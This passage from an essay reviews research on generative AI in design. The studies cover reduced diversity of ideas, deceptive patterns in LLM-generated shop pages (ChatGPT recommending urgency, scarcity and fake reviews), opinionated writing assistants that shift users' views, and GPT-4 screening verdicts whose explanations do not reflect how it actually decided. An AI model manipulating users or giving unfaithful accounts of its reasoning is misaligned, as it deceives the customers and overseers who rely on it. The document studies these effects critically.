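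But the AI ideas were more alike than the students' ideas. The researchers turned each idea into a vector, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair in a pool. Similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The students' ideas had an average similarity of 0.22, while the two GPT-4 pools averaged 0.41 and 0.43. The researchers also reanalysed data from three earlier studies and found that the AI ideas were less diverse in each.

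People who judge one idea at a time will hardly notice the narrower range. Raters found GPT-4's ideas only a little less novel than the students', at 36 to 37 per cent against 41 per cent. Someone who sees an adjustable laptop stand may find it fairly new, and will notice that the pool also contains an adjustable book stand only if they look at all the ideas together.

Newer models produced more diverse ideas, though not consistently. Terwiesch and colleagues define diversity as 1 minus the average similarity. By this measure, the students scored 0.773 and the first GPT-4 scored 0.585. Three models from 2024 and early 2025 scored between 0.752 and 0.756, but o3-mini, also from early 2025, scored only 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers. A pool that mixed ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, which was statistically indistinguishable from the students' score. Today's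 models are newer than any in this comparison, and we can't confidently predict their scores from these results.

These figures also overstate the variety of ideas that designers working separately would get from the models. When a model writes a long list of ideas in one conversation, it can take account of what is already on the list. Twenty designers in twenty studios would each start a new conversation, so the model couldn't take account of what it had suggested to the others. Terwiesch and colleagues approximated this situation by opening a separate session of GPT-4o for every idea, and diversity fell from 0.679 to 0.452. Real designers would word their requests differently, so this is something like a worst case, although De Freitas and colleagues argue that superficial changes to a prompt make little difference.

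Designers who work with a model also contribute ideas, which could restore some of the variety. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) ran an experiment in which 2,234 participants made 11,024 advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each participant with either another person or an AI agent running on GPT-4o. For 40 minutes, both partners could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI agent.

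Participants with an AI partner produced 50 per cent more advertisements per person than those in human pairs. Independent raters scored their texts 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.13 points lower. The texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral calculated the average text vector for each condition and measured how far each participant's advertisements lay from it. The distance was 0.303 for human pairs and 0.094 lower, or roughly 30 per cent, for participants working with an AI. This distance measures convergence rather than fixation. If each participant had repeated a single idea throughout the session, but the ideas had differed between participants, the advertisements would still have been far from the average.

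Participants who left more of the writing to the AI produced texts closer to the average. However, they chose how much to delegate, so people with fewer ideas of their own may have delegated more. The comparison between human pairs and people working with the AI is stronger evidence because participants were assigned at random, but the experiment had no group that worked alone. Each human pair drew on two different people, while the other participants all worked with the same model, so part of the difference could come from the lack of a second person. The diversity result also covers only the text of the advertisements.

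Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where the two kinds performed about equally well overall, so the similarity did not visibly hurt the client. But an advertisement that does well among a few competitors can still lose its effect once everyone's advertisements look the same, and this test could not measure that.

### Where a generated website loses its variety

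Researchers can follow convergence through a whole project by studying websites. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 sites that graduate students had built with Lovable, a tool that turns prompts into working websites. Each student worked for a different real business, such as a bakery, a gym or a nail salon, and the grading explicitly rewarded original designs that avoided a generic AI look.

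The researchers used an image-recognition model to compare the home pages of the 73 sites. They could sort 64 of the sites into six visual types, though other reasonable settings produced three to twelve groups. On a similarity index with a maximum of 100, pairs of sites averaged 23, while the typical site scored 49 with its closest match. Nobody has yet checked how well this index agrees with human judgements of similarity.

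Shin and colleagues drew on 63 sources about the practice, and on trials of six tools, to divide the making of such a site into stages. Together with Boussioux and colleagues' recordings of nine students at work, these stages give a fairly detailed but tentative account of where variety disappears.

The narrowing begins with the choice of platform. All the students used Lovable, so they worked with the same underlying model, templates and ready-made components. The first prompt narrowed the range further, because some of the intentions the students voiced while thinking aloud never reached the text they typed. The model then generated the site, using its defaults for the layout, colours and typefaces they had left open.

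Next, the student reviews a page that already looks finished, with no alternatives to compare it with. Most spoken verdicts were quick and general, such as "good" or "cute". Students mentioned originality in only 3.4 per cent of 440 verdicts (about 15), even though it counted towards the grade. The student then refines the page and finally publishes it. As a session went on, requests shrank from substantial changes to small, generic adjustments, and students often left in faults they had pointed out themselves.

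Shin and colleagues consider the first prompt and the refinement most important because that is when person and model negotiate the design. The recordings suggest that the review is just as important, since a student who doesn't ask whether the page is distinctive has no reason to make it more so. Convergence may have made the first pages alike, and fixation may have kept each student close to her first page, but nine recordings are too few to establish this.

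The students had little chance of noticing the problem. Among the 58 who answered a survey, neither sense of control nor satisfaction was detectably related to how unusual their site was. Boussioux and colleagues call this "authored ignorance", meaning that a person feels she directed the work but cannot see the other sites she would need for comparison. The survey did not ask whether students thought their sites were original, so the data don't fully support the label. Still, a designer's sense of control is poor evidence about convergence, because it depends on what happened in her own session.

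The study's main weakness is the lack of a comparable set of websites made without AI. Websites had already become more similar after 2007, which Goree and others (2021) attributed partly to shared code libraries and the demands of mobile phones. Some of the similarity may therefore come from web design in general. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the models' defaults play a part. It reports that pages generated by language models tend to share one very specific look. Pages from every model tested became more diverse when the prompts also specified design attributes drawn from a large collection. The models could evidently produce other designs for the same content, but seldom did so without these attributes in the prompt.

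### The best of many ideas

Similarity is not bad in itself. A team that will build only one concept needs a very good one, and it can throw the others away. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore treat the generation of ideas as a search, in which each idea is a random draw from a distribution of quality. If the draws are independent and quality follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best of n ideas is:

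expected best = μ + σ × m(n)

Here μ is the average quality of the ideas, σ is the standard deviation of their quality, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. m(n) is about 1.54 for ten ideas and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from ten ideas to a hundred therefore raises the expected quality of the best idea by slightly less than one standard deviation. The formula also assumes that someone recognises the best idea.

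In an invented example, people's ideas have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's ideas are better on average, at 0.2, but vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

| Ideas | Calculation | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from people | 0 + 1 × 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 10 from the model | 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.54 | 1.28 |
| 100 from the model, all independent | 0.2 + 0.7 × 2.51 | 1.96 |
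| 100 from the model, worth only 10 independent ones | 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.54 | 1.28 |

With ten ideas each, people's best idea beats the model's despite their lower average, because their ideas vary more in quality and the bad ones can be discarded. In this example, the model needs about 23 independent ideas to overtake ten from people, so a hundred are easily enough. But if the hundred are ten concepts, each in ten equally good versions, ninety of them add nothing.

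Real ideas are rarely exact duplicates, but their quality can still be correlated. If every pair of ideas has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(n), because whatever the ideas share makes them all better or worse together and leaves less variation to choose from. At a correlation of about 0.62, the best of a hundred ideas is expected to be only as good as the best of ten uncorrelated ones. The product study measured a different kind of similarity, in what the texts were about. Two laptop stands with similar descriptions can still differ greatly in quality.

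The invented case is also less favorable to AI than the product study, in which the quality of GPT-4's ideas varied about as much as that of the students' ideas. If the model's standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.7, the expected best of ten of its ideas is 1.74, compared with 1.54 for the people. A hundred ideas so repetitive that they are equivalent to only ten give the same 1.74. A single team would then gain from using the model, however repetitive its ideas were.

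Convergence can still make the whole field worse off. If ten companies each have ten independent ideas from their own designers, each company's best idea will score 1.54 on average, and the best of all hundred will average 2.51. Suppose all ten companies then switch to the model with the higher average and the standard deviation of 1, and it gives each of them the same ten ideas. Each company's expected best rises to 1.74, so none has a reason to switch back, but the expected best in the whole field falls to 1.74 as well.

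### When more ideas widen the search

People who favour using AI for ideas reply that it raises average quality and lets a team explore far more than it could alone. The product study supports both claims. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased a pool of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. The students' ideas furthest from any AI idea also tended to have lower purchase intent, so missing them was often no great loss.

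This reply works best for a team that generates and examines a large pool of concepts, draws on several models or varied starting points, and does not mind if competitors arrive at something similar. A familiar layout can even be an advantage in a payment form. Boussioux and colleagues cite research in which people preferred typical designs at first and came to prefer unusual ones only after seeing them repeatedly.

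Asking for more proposals to get more variety works less well for the design manager who looked at five bins and approved the third. She saw neither the hundred ideas nor their variety, and the ease of generating more didn't help her because she had stopped asking. The critics are also more convincing when a design must stand out, as a brand's usually must, or when many designers send similar requests to the same model. Some ideas are also hard to reach by generating more. In the pool of 1,000, the distance to the most remote student idea had fallen only from 0.762 to 0.711.

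A similar trade-off exists without AI. De Freitas and colleagues describe design contests in which entrants who can see the leading entries produce better work on average, but less original work, than entrants in blind contests. In both settings, seeing good examples improves people's work but also makes it more like the examples, so it matters whether a designer has ideas of her own before she sees them.

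The designer's request also affects how varied the ideas are. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o find new solutions to problems that students had identified, which raised diversity from 0.679 to 0.739. Adding random personas to the prompt, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, did slightly better at 0.757, so variety can also come from sources other than people. For images, *Focus Gen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also found that simulated personas increased variety, though they recovered only part of the variety that comparable groups of people produced. A random persona may lead the model to a more unusual bin, but it adds no information about a particular train. A designer who has heard the cleaners complain about newspapers on the luggage racks can ask for ways to collect them.

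## How values enter a design by default

Asking the model for ways to collect newspapers also sets a value, because it implies that the cleaners' work matters. Few prompts do this, so the model's defaults often determine whose interests the design favours.

Suppose the railway company wants a web page where passengers can sign up for a discount card. A product manager asks a generative model for "a modern sign-up page for our rail card". She doesn't mention how the company will use people's email addresses, how they can leave the scheme, or how hard the page should push them to join. The model fills these gaps with features common on commercial sites: a large orange "Join now" button, a small grey link for people who don't want the card, and a pre-ticked newsletter box. The manager checks the logo and the spelling, tests the form and publishes the page.

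The page now favors a larger mailing list over passengers' free choice, though neither the manager nor the engineers who built the model decided that it should. If a colleague had suggested sending everyone the newsletter unless they objected, the manager might well have refused. On a working page, the ticked box looked like part of the form, but a rough sketch with an empty space below the email field would have made her think about what belonged there.

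### From a value to a requirement

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, is meant to make such choices deliberate. Designers who use it consider values from the start of a project, and their work has three parts. In the conceptual part, they work out whom the design affects and which values are at stake. In the empirical part, they find out what those people care about and how they behave, for instance by interviewing them. In the technical part, they examine which features support or undermine the values.

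Some of the people a product affects never use it. For Bram's recycling poster, passengers would be the direct stakeholders and cleaners the indirect ones, and he would have had to consider both. Many designers don't work this way, and *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as contested and unevenly adopted.

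Nobody can build "the health of cleaners" directly, because it is too general. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2013) proposed a hierarchy with three levels to get from a value to something a designer can draw. Values are at the top. Below them are norms, which say what to aim for or avoid, and at the bottom are design requirements, which are specific enough to check. For the train, an invented example might look like this:

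| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | The health of cleaners |
| Norm | Cleaners should not have to stretch or lift heavy loads to collect newspapers |
| Design requirement | The newspaper container opens at waist height and weighs no more than five kilograms when full |

Each level makes the one above it more specific and exists for its sake. The lower levels don't follow logically from the value, since another team could start from the same value and arrive at lighter trolleys or a second cleaner on each shift. Someone has to judge whether a requirement still serves its value, and writing down all three levels lets others dispute that judgement. A cleaner might say that the weight is no problem but reaching across the seats hurts her back.

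A generated design contains only the bottom level. To find the rest, the product manager would have to start from the ticked box and ask what it is for. The norm above it might be that as many customers as possible should receive the newsletter, and the value above that might be sales. This is a reconstruction, because one feature can serve several values. Somebody could defend the same box as a convenience for passengers who want news about delays. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle which value the box serves, because such explanations often fail to match the interface. But the exercise does give her a question about the form that she can answer.

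### Eighteen designers with one value each

Naming a value at the start of a project may not be enough to carry it through. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues gave 18 interaction designers 20 minutes to sketch a new AI-powered technology that would support designers three years from now. Each designer first chose one value to build the concept around, from a list of ten: accountability, autonomy, creativity, efficiency, growth, identity, ownership, privacy, sustainability and trust. They then developed their ideas with AI tools they already knew, such as ChatGPT or Midjourney, while thinking aloud. A 45-minute interview followed. The designers had between 2 and 24 years of professional experience, and all had used generative AI in their work.

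Designers chose efficiency most often. Those who did usually made quick progress. They named their value, received suggestions that seemed to fit it, and started sketching. Many of their sketches had similar features, such as automated workflows and help prioritizing tasks. Designers who chose creativity, sustainability, autonomy or growth more often reworded their prompts and rejected the results. They were also more likely to say, without being asked, what the AI tool could not do.

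Sixteen of the 18 designers struggled to put their value into concrete terms. One knew that the concept should boost users' creativity, but not what this meant for the interface. In van de Poel's hierarchy, this designer had a value but no norm. A model can hide this difficulty by proposing features straight away, which takes the designer from value to features without a norm in between. The features may be good, but nobody has worked out what would make them serve creativity.

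Some designers accepted such features because they sounded technically competent. One recognised a few technical terms in ChatGPT's suggestions, could connect them to the chosen value, and adopted the suggestions without much thought. The same designer later realised that one AI system had defined the possibilities for another. The researchers saw this pattern in 13 of the 18 designers during early work on their ideas. They think the technical language and the apparent fit with the designer's value reinforced each other, making the suggestions seem both expert and supportive of the designer's aims.

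A designer's stated value is sometimes hard to find in the finished sketch. A designer who chose autonomy drew a tool that automatically checks whether parts of a design meet an organisation's standards, with no visible way to override it. Another chose sustainability and proposed a system that measures how sustainable products are, but the sketch leaves out the energy its computing would use. The designers may have been aware of these conflicts and run out of time to draw a solution. Working with a single value also made it easier to overlook the others.

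They were better at noticing that something was wrong. One felt that the AI's ideas for giving users control created only the appearance of choice, but couldn't say exactly why. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues regard this kind of discomfort as a resource. A team that can't define autonomy may still be able to use it to list what the design must not do to people. This depends on somebody feeling uncomfortable, though, and a designer who sees pre-ticked newsletter boxes every day may not.

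Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues think the tools designers routinely use had already narrowed the range of values that seemed available to them, but their study cannot establish this. The designers chose their values before using any AI tool in the session, so their use of the tools there could not have influenced the choice. Years of earlier use could have, but the study had no comparison group of designers without that experience. The task offers a simpler explanation, since designers who have to invent a tool for designers will probably think about what slows designers down. One participant gave nearly that reason, citing rushed deliverables and badly allocated resources at the studio.

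Time pressure may also explain why designers accepted suggestions, since they had only 20 minutes to invent a technology. The researchers reject this explanation and argue that designers accepted the suggestions because they seemed technically authoritative. Turning creativity into an interface may also be just as hard with a pencil. Interviews with 18 people are good evidence that these things happen and of what they feel like to the designer, but provide little evidence of how common they are among designers in general or how much the tools contribute.

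### Deceptive design in generated shops

The values that enter a design by default are easier to observe in online shops, where the interests of the company and its customers often conflict and the outcome is visible on the page. A deceptive design, or dark pattern, is an interface that pushes users towards choices against their interests. Examples include fake customer reviews and countdown timers for offers that never end.

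In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people use ChatGPT to build a page for an imaginary shoe shop. Half made a product overview, and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. All then asked for two revisions, either to sell more of the shop's own shoe or to gain more subscribers. The researchers kept only sessions with neutral requests, which they defined as requests that did not mention buttons or other design elements, ask ChatGPT to highlight anything, or use words such as "force".

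All 20 final pages contained at least one deceptive design, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. Only six of the 20 first versions contained any, so most of the deception appeared after participants had twice asked for more sales or subscribers. Their requests named no deceptive techniques, but they mentioned only the shop's interests and set no limits on how to pursue them. Unlike the product manager with the rail card, who had left the value judgement open, these participants made part of it themselves and left the rest to be filled in by ChatGPT's output.

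ChatGPT was quite open about the methods it used. In one reply, it recommended "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof", along with discounts. It gave almost no warnings. The closest it came was a remark in one session that a ticked newsletter box needed careful handling to avoid negative reactions, which concerns the shop's reputation more than its customers. In another session, it advised replacing the invented reviews with real feedback "if available".

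Most participants, seventeen in all, were satisfied or very satisfied with the design. When the researchers asked directly about the page's morality, nine rated it positively and five neutrally, and only four objected to such things as fake reviews or false urgency. The participants knew that the shop didn't exist, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Still, one participant who rated the page's morality positively mentioned in the same answer that its reviews were made up.

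In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked without participants and varied the instructions systematically. In two studies, they generated 1,296 shop components, such as shopping carts, search panels and membership cancellation forms. The first study used four models that ranked highly in 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3. Each model produced 15 types of component, six times each, under three conditions. The instructions named no priority in the first condition and contained nine business rules in the second, such as maximising sales and minimising abandoned carts. In the third, they contained seven user rules, such as giving clear feedback and supporting efficient use.

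Coders with a background in interaction design found at least one deceptive design in 55.8 per cent of the 1,080 components in this study, and two or more in 30.6 per cent. Without a stated priority, the rate was 52.5 per cent. Business rules raised it to 68.3 per cent and user rules lowered it to 46.7 per cent, though that decrease could be due to chance. The rate varied much more by type of component than by instructions. All 72 banners for special offers contained a deceptive design, as did 95.8 per cent of the membership sign-up forms, but only 5.6 per cent of the search panels did.

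These rates depend on a broad definition of deception. Of the 1,061 instances, 226 involved colour used to encourage action, such as a red button meant to create urgency. The coders also counted forms that collected personal information without a privacy policy. Many people would not call a red button deceptive, and the coders often needed the model's explanation to decide. Relying on these explanations could have inflated the effect of the business rules. If a model is instructed to maximise sales, its explanation of a red button may be more likely to mention sales, even if the button would have been red anyway. Some of the 15.8 points may therefore come from different explanations of similar designs.

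The audit also found a different mix of deceptive designs from that on shopping sites, which suggests that models may not simply reproduce common commercial practice. Chen and colleagues compared their results with a study of 11,000 shopping sites by Mathur and others (2019). Social pressure and appeals to common biases, including warnings about low stock, made up 91 per cent of the deceptive designs on those sites, but only 14 per cent of those in the generated components. Misleading visual presentation made up 5.6 per cent on the sites and 63.2 per cent in the components. The comparison is uneven because reviews and stock warnings belong on whole pages, and Krauß and colleagues did find them on the pages their participants generated. Still, a reviewer who knows only the deceptive designs common on human-made shopping sites could miss many of those in the generated components.

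### Why asking for a user-friendly page is not enough

The user rules probably had so little effect because they were about usability, which they treated as visible functions, consistency and efficient tasks. A huge, bright "Join now" button is visible and efficient. A page can make it very easy to buy something the customer doesn't need, and asking for a "user-friendly" page in a prompt doesn't specify whether refusing should be easy too.

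Chen and colleagues therefore tried three other instructions in a second study. The first told the models to avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns. The second spelled out six kinds of deception to avoid. The third listed twelve rules based on human values, including privacy, autonomy, trust and informed consent, which the researchers adapted from a framework by Friedman and Kahn. This study covered only two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and six types of component. Each model made 36 components per instruction, which the researchers compared with the matching components from the first study.

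| Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro: deceptive components out of 36 | DeepSeek-V3: deceptive components out of 36 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated priority | 22 | 17 | 54.2% |
| Usability rules | 19 | 22 | 56.9% |
| Avoid deception | 17 | 18 | 48.6% |
| Six kinds of deception to avoid | 16 | 17 | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules based on human values | 11 | 17 | 38.9% |

The human-values prompt did best, at 15.3 points below the rate without a stated priority, but the differences between the five instructions were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The whole reduction also came from Gemini, whose count halved, while DeepSeek's didn't change. The values prompt also told the models to disclose what information they collect, and missing disclosure was one of the things the coders counted, so that rule may account for much of the reduction. If so, a designer's prompt works best when it turns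 a value into a specific instruction.

Even with all twelve rules, 28 of the 72 components contained a deceptive design, so the prompt can't replace a team's review of values before release. Giving that review to a model also has problems. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Schäfer and others (2025) in which GPT-4o was asked to make parts of websites less manipulative. It removed the code behind potential dark patterns in 45 per cent of cases, and sometimes added new ones.

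A studio that changes models may change the values in its drafts even if it keeps the same prompts. When Krauß and colleagues entered five of their participants' prompt sequences into other systems, the final pages contained zero to two deceptive designs with Gemini 1.5 Flash and two to six with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with one to nine in ChatGPT's original pages. Gemini sometimes failed to carry out its own proposed changes, which may partly explain its low count. All the models in these tests have successors, which may produce more or fewer deceptive designs.

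### Suggestions that shift people's own views

A designer can miss a default value that she would have objected to, and the default might also change what she would object to. The best evidence for this second effect comes from experiments on writing assistants. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and the opinions they reported as their own in a survey afterwards.

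*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) extends this work to questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, some people wrote short essays while an assistant offered to complete their sentences, always leaning towards the same answer. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the views of people who saw these suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than the views of people who did not. The shift also occurred among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those with AI help thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift.

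These were not design tasks, and the researchers had made the assistants one-sided on purpose. Looking at generated layouts is also different from composing an argument, so it is uncertain whether a model's ordinary defaults would shift a designer's values in the same way. But like the biased assistants, those defaults can lean in the same direction every time. If fifty suggestions in a row present fewer clicks as an improvement, a designer may come to see it as one, even for a form that asks people to give up their privacy.

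The finding about people who accepted no suggestions is the most worrying for human control. If just reading suggestions can influence a designer, a record of rejecting them all is weaker evidence of independent judgement.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of an idea is his. Designers could write down their values first too, but a team would do better to add the norm and at least one requirement. The 18 designers chose a value before they opened their tools, yet a single word did little to keep many of them from being swayed by a plausible list of features. "Autonomy" is compatible with almost any sign-up page, but the requirement "passengers must be able to decline as easily as they accept" rules out the small grey link.

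### How a model can help with values

Having to explain a value to a model can help designers clarify it. One of the 18 designers started with creativity and had to explain the idea to ChatGPT repeatedly, correcting misunderstandings that wouldn't arise with a sketchbook. In the process, this designer realised that the value was more specifically the ability to make unexpected connections between distant concepts. Another said that working with AI forced them to articulate why they valued something, as well as what they valued.

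Two other designers found the same pressure "cognitively taxing", especially when repeated attempts brought the results no closer to what they meant. The study also doesn't show that a model is better for this purpose than a colleague, whose misunderstandings can be just as useful and who may know the project. But a colleague is not always available, and few would listen patiently to many versions of the same explanation.

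A model can also name groups of people that a team has forgotten, provided the designers ask. If the railway company's designers ask who besides the passengers has to deal with a bin on a train, a model will probably mention cleaners, maintenance staff, people who use wheelchairs, and security officers who worry about hidden objects. Models tend to produce what is common, which causes trouble when they fill in a brief but helps here, because the team wants the groups that any experienced person would have thought of.

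Such a list is a good start for the conceptual part of value sensitive design, but it can't adequately replace the empirical part. A model can write a convincing paragraph about what cleaners want, and it may even be right, but the team can't tell without talking to a cleaner. The paragraph could also do harm if it makes the team feel they have already consulted her. Even a value that comes from a real conversation will affect the project only if whoever compares the concepts and chooses one still takes it into account.

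## Who selects the concept when a model ranks the options

Design teams often compare concepts with a weighted matrix, a table that combines several judgements of each concept into one number. The team lists its criteria, assigns them weights that reflect their importance and add up to 1, and scores every concept on each criterion. A concept's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion.

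Suppose the railway company has two concepts for signing up to its discount card. Concept A copies the passenger's details from her phone, so she only has to confirm them. Concept B makes her type them in but collects only what the card requires. The team scores both concepts out of ten on ease, privacy and cost, with a higher cost score meaning that the concept is cheaper to build.

| Concept | Ease | Privacy | Cost | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
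|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

With the first weights, A wins with a total of 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2. If someone moves 0.2 of the weight from ease to privacy, B wins by a larger margin, even though the concepts and scores are the same. A leads by three points on ease and trails by six on privacy, so it wins only when ease weighs more than twice as much as privacy. Whoever sets the weights can therefore determine which concept wins before anyone selects one.

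People can also change the result through the scores and the list of criteria. With the first weights, one more point for B on ease would produce a tie. If the team had left privacy off the list, A would have won with any split of the weight between ease and cost that gave ease some weight. But a matrix records these judgements, so colleagues can dispute them.

When a manager asks a generative model which concept is better, its ranking implicitly weighs ease against privacy, and she may never see those weights. The model can add a matrix to justify the ranking, but it may not have used that matrix to produce it, just as the explanations of generated interfaces often failed to match the interfaces. She can avoid part of this problem by supplying her own weights. Otherwise, her control depends on how critically she treats the ranking.

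### Screening 48 proposals at MIT Solve

In a field experiment first described in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested how people treat a model's verdicts. They worked with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology organisation that runs yearly competitions for technology projects with a social purpose. Its staff normally screen out about half of the applications before external judges read the rest. The researchers randomly sampled 48 of the 531 applications to a 2024 competition on access to health care.

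Screeners apply five criteria. An application must be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the competition's question, depend on technology, and be good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time. MIT Solve's staff consider the first and last criteria subjective and the other three objective.

The researchers gave GPT-4 a separate prompt for each criterion. Each prompt contained the competition's question, one application from the previous year that had passed, one that had failed, and the new application. The researchers asked the model to reason step by step, then give a percentage for how likely the application was to meet the criterion. They also told it to "let no solution not clearly meeting the criterion pass".

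A proposal needed 75 per cent on every criterion to pass, and 20 of the 48 did. The researchers chose this threshold because MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half of the applications. They call it somewhat arbitrary and warn that the percentages were not true probabilities. The threshold determined much of the outcome in advance, as the weights in a decision matrix do.

Of the 228 evaluators, 72 were connected with MIT Solve, and the researchers counted them as experts. The other 156 were students or recent graduates without that connection. Each evaluator was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's verdict on each criterion, or the verdict with written reasons. Everyone could read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes. They made 3,002 decisions in total.

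| | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Decisions that matched GPT-4's | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Passed when GPT-4 passed the proposal | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Passed when GPT-4 rejected it on an objective criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Passed when GPT-4 rejected it on subjective criteria | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without written reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than screeners without AI help. The reasons made no detectable difference to how often screeners followed GPT-4 when it passed a proposal or rejected it on an objective criterion. When it rejected a proposal on a subjective criterion, screeners followed it about 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons.

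The subjective rejections are also where GPT-4 differed most from people. Without AI, screeners passed 76.3 per cent of the proposals GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds and 78.0 per cent of the ones it passed. Its subjective judgements therefore barely predicted what people decided without AI, yet they changed a large share of the decisions once people saw them.

Experts followed GPT-4's rejections about as much as non-experts did. GPT-4's explanations of why a proposal should pass raised the pass rate by about 16 points among non-experts but only 3 among experts.

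Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks, a crude measure of thought. For proposals that GPT-4 rejected on objective criteria, more clicks went with more rejections by screeners in all three conditions, though the link was weaker when screeners saw explained verdicts. These estimates support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that screeners who engaged more deeply overrode more of these GPT-4 rejections, especially the explained ones.

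### Two analyses of the same decisions

The researchers' second analysis, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that screeners with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with GPT-4's recommendations, particularly when these were rejections. The figure is probably in percentage points, because agreement rose from 54 per cent without AI to 73 per cent when screeners saw only GPT-4's verdict, a relative increase of 35 per cent.

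This result is compatible with the 9 points in the 2024 analysis because the two figures measure different things. The 9 points measure how many more proposals screeners rejected, whatever GPT-4 recommended. The 19 points measure agreement with GPT-4 on both rejections and passes, including the extra proposals that people passed because GPT-4 had passed them. In the 9-point figure, those extra passes partly offset the extra rejections.

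The two analyses differ more in what they say about quality. No answer key existed for these proposals, so the researchers collected ratings in a separate exercise. Judges from MIT Solve each rated six randomly chosen proposals on four qualities, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each proposal. They then compared the proposals that screeners had passed with those they had rejected. A wider gap means that the screeners separated strong proposals from weak ones better, as the judges saw them. The estimates in the 2024 analysis add up to these gaps, in rating points:

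| Quality rated by the judges | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The 2024 analysis states that people who saw the AI's verdicts without explanations chose better than both other groups, but its estimates show both AI groups ahead of people working alone on every quality, with little difference between those two groups. The 2025 analysis fits these estimates better. It finds that both AI conditions outperformed human-only screening and that explanations increased compliance with the AI's verdicts without improving quality.

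A newer version of the analysis seems to have changed the benchmark. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Okoone, the new benchmark came from four experts. GPT-4's verdicts alone brought evaluators' decisions closer to the experts', but adding its reasons removed that improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that explained verdicts led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that the experts wanted to advance. Wright incorrectly describes all 228 evaluators as experienced, although 156 were students or recent graduates.

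The finding that explanations add nothing to quality has held up under different measures, but it is unclear whether people who read the explanations still choose better than people without AI. All the measures rely on expert opinion, and the experiment did not track whether the proposals that impressed the judges went on to help patients.

Average quality can also hide the loss of the best concept, the loss that matters most in creative work. Suppose five concepts are worth 9, 6, 6, 3 and 3 points. A team working alone keeps the 9, one 6 and both 3s, for an average of 5.25. With a model's help, it keeps only the two 6s, which raises the average to 6 but leaves out the 9. Something like this may have happened at MIT Solve, since the 2025 analysis mentions signs that explanations increased the rejection of unconventional proposals with high potential.

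### How written reasons change a choice

An explanation could help a screener catch a model's mistake. If GPT-4 rejects a proposal for lacking a prototype and the application describes one, the screener can see that the reason is false. A statement such as "the quality does not justify a reviewer's time" is harder to test because it gives her no single fact to check. She can still disagree, but the model has supplied a finished argument while her own is still vague.

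The 2025 analysis found that people agreed more when the explanations were persuasive and consistent across the five criteria, though neither property makes a verdict correct. A language model writes the explanation and the verdict in the same process, and Lane and colleagues stress that the explanation is a plausible account rather than a record of how the model decided.

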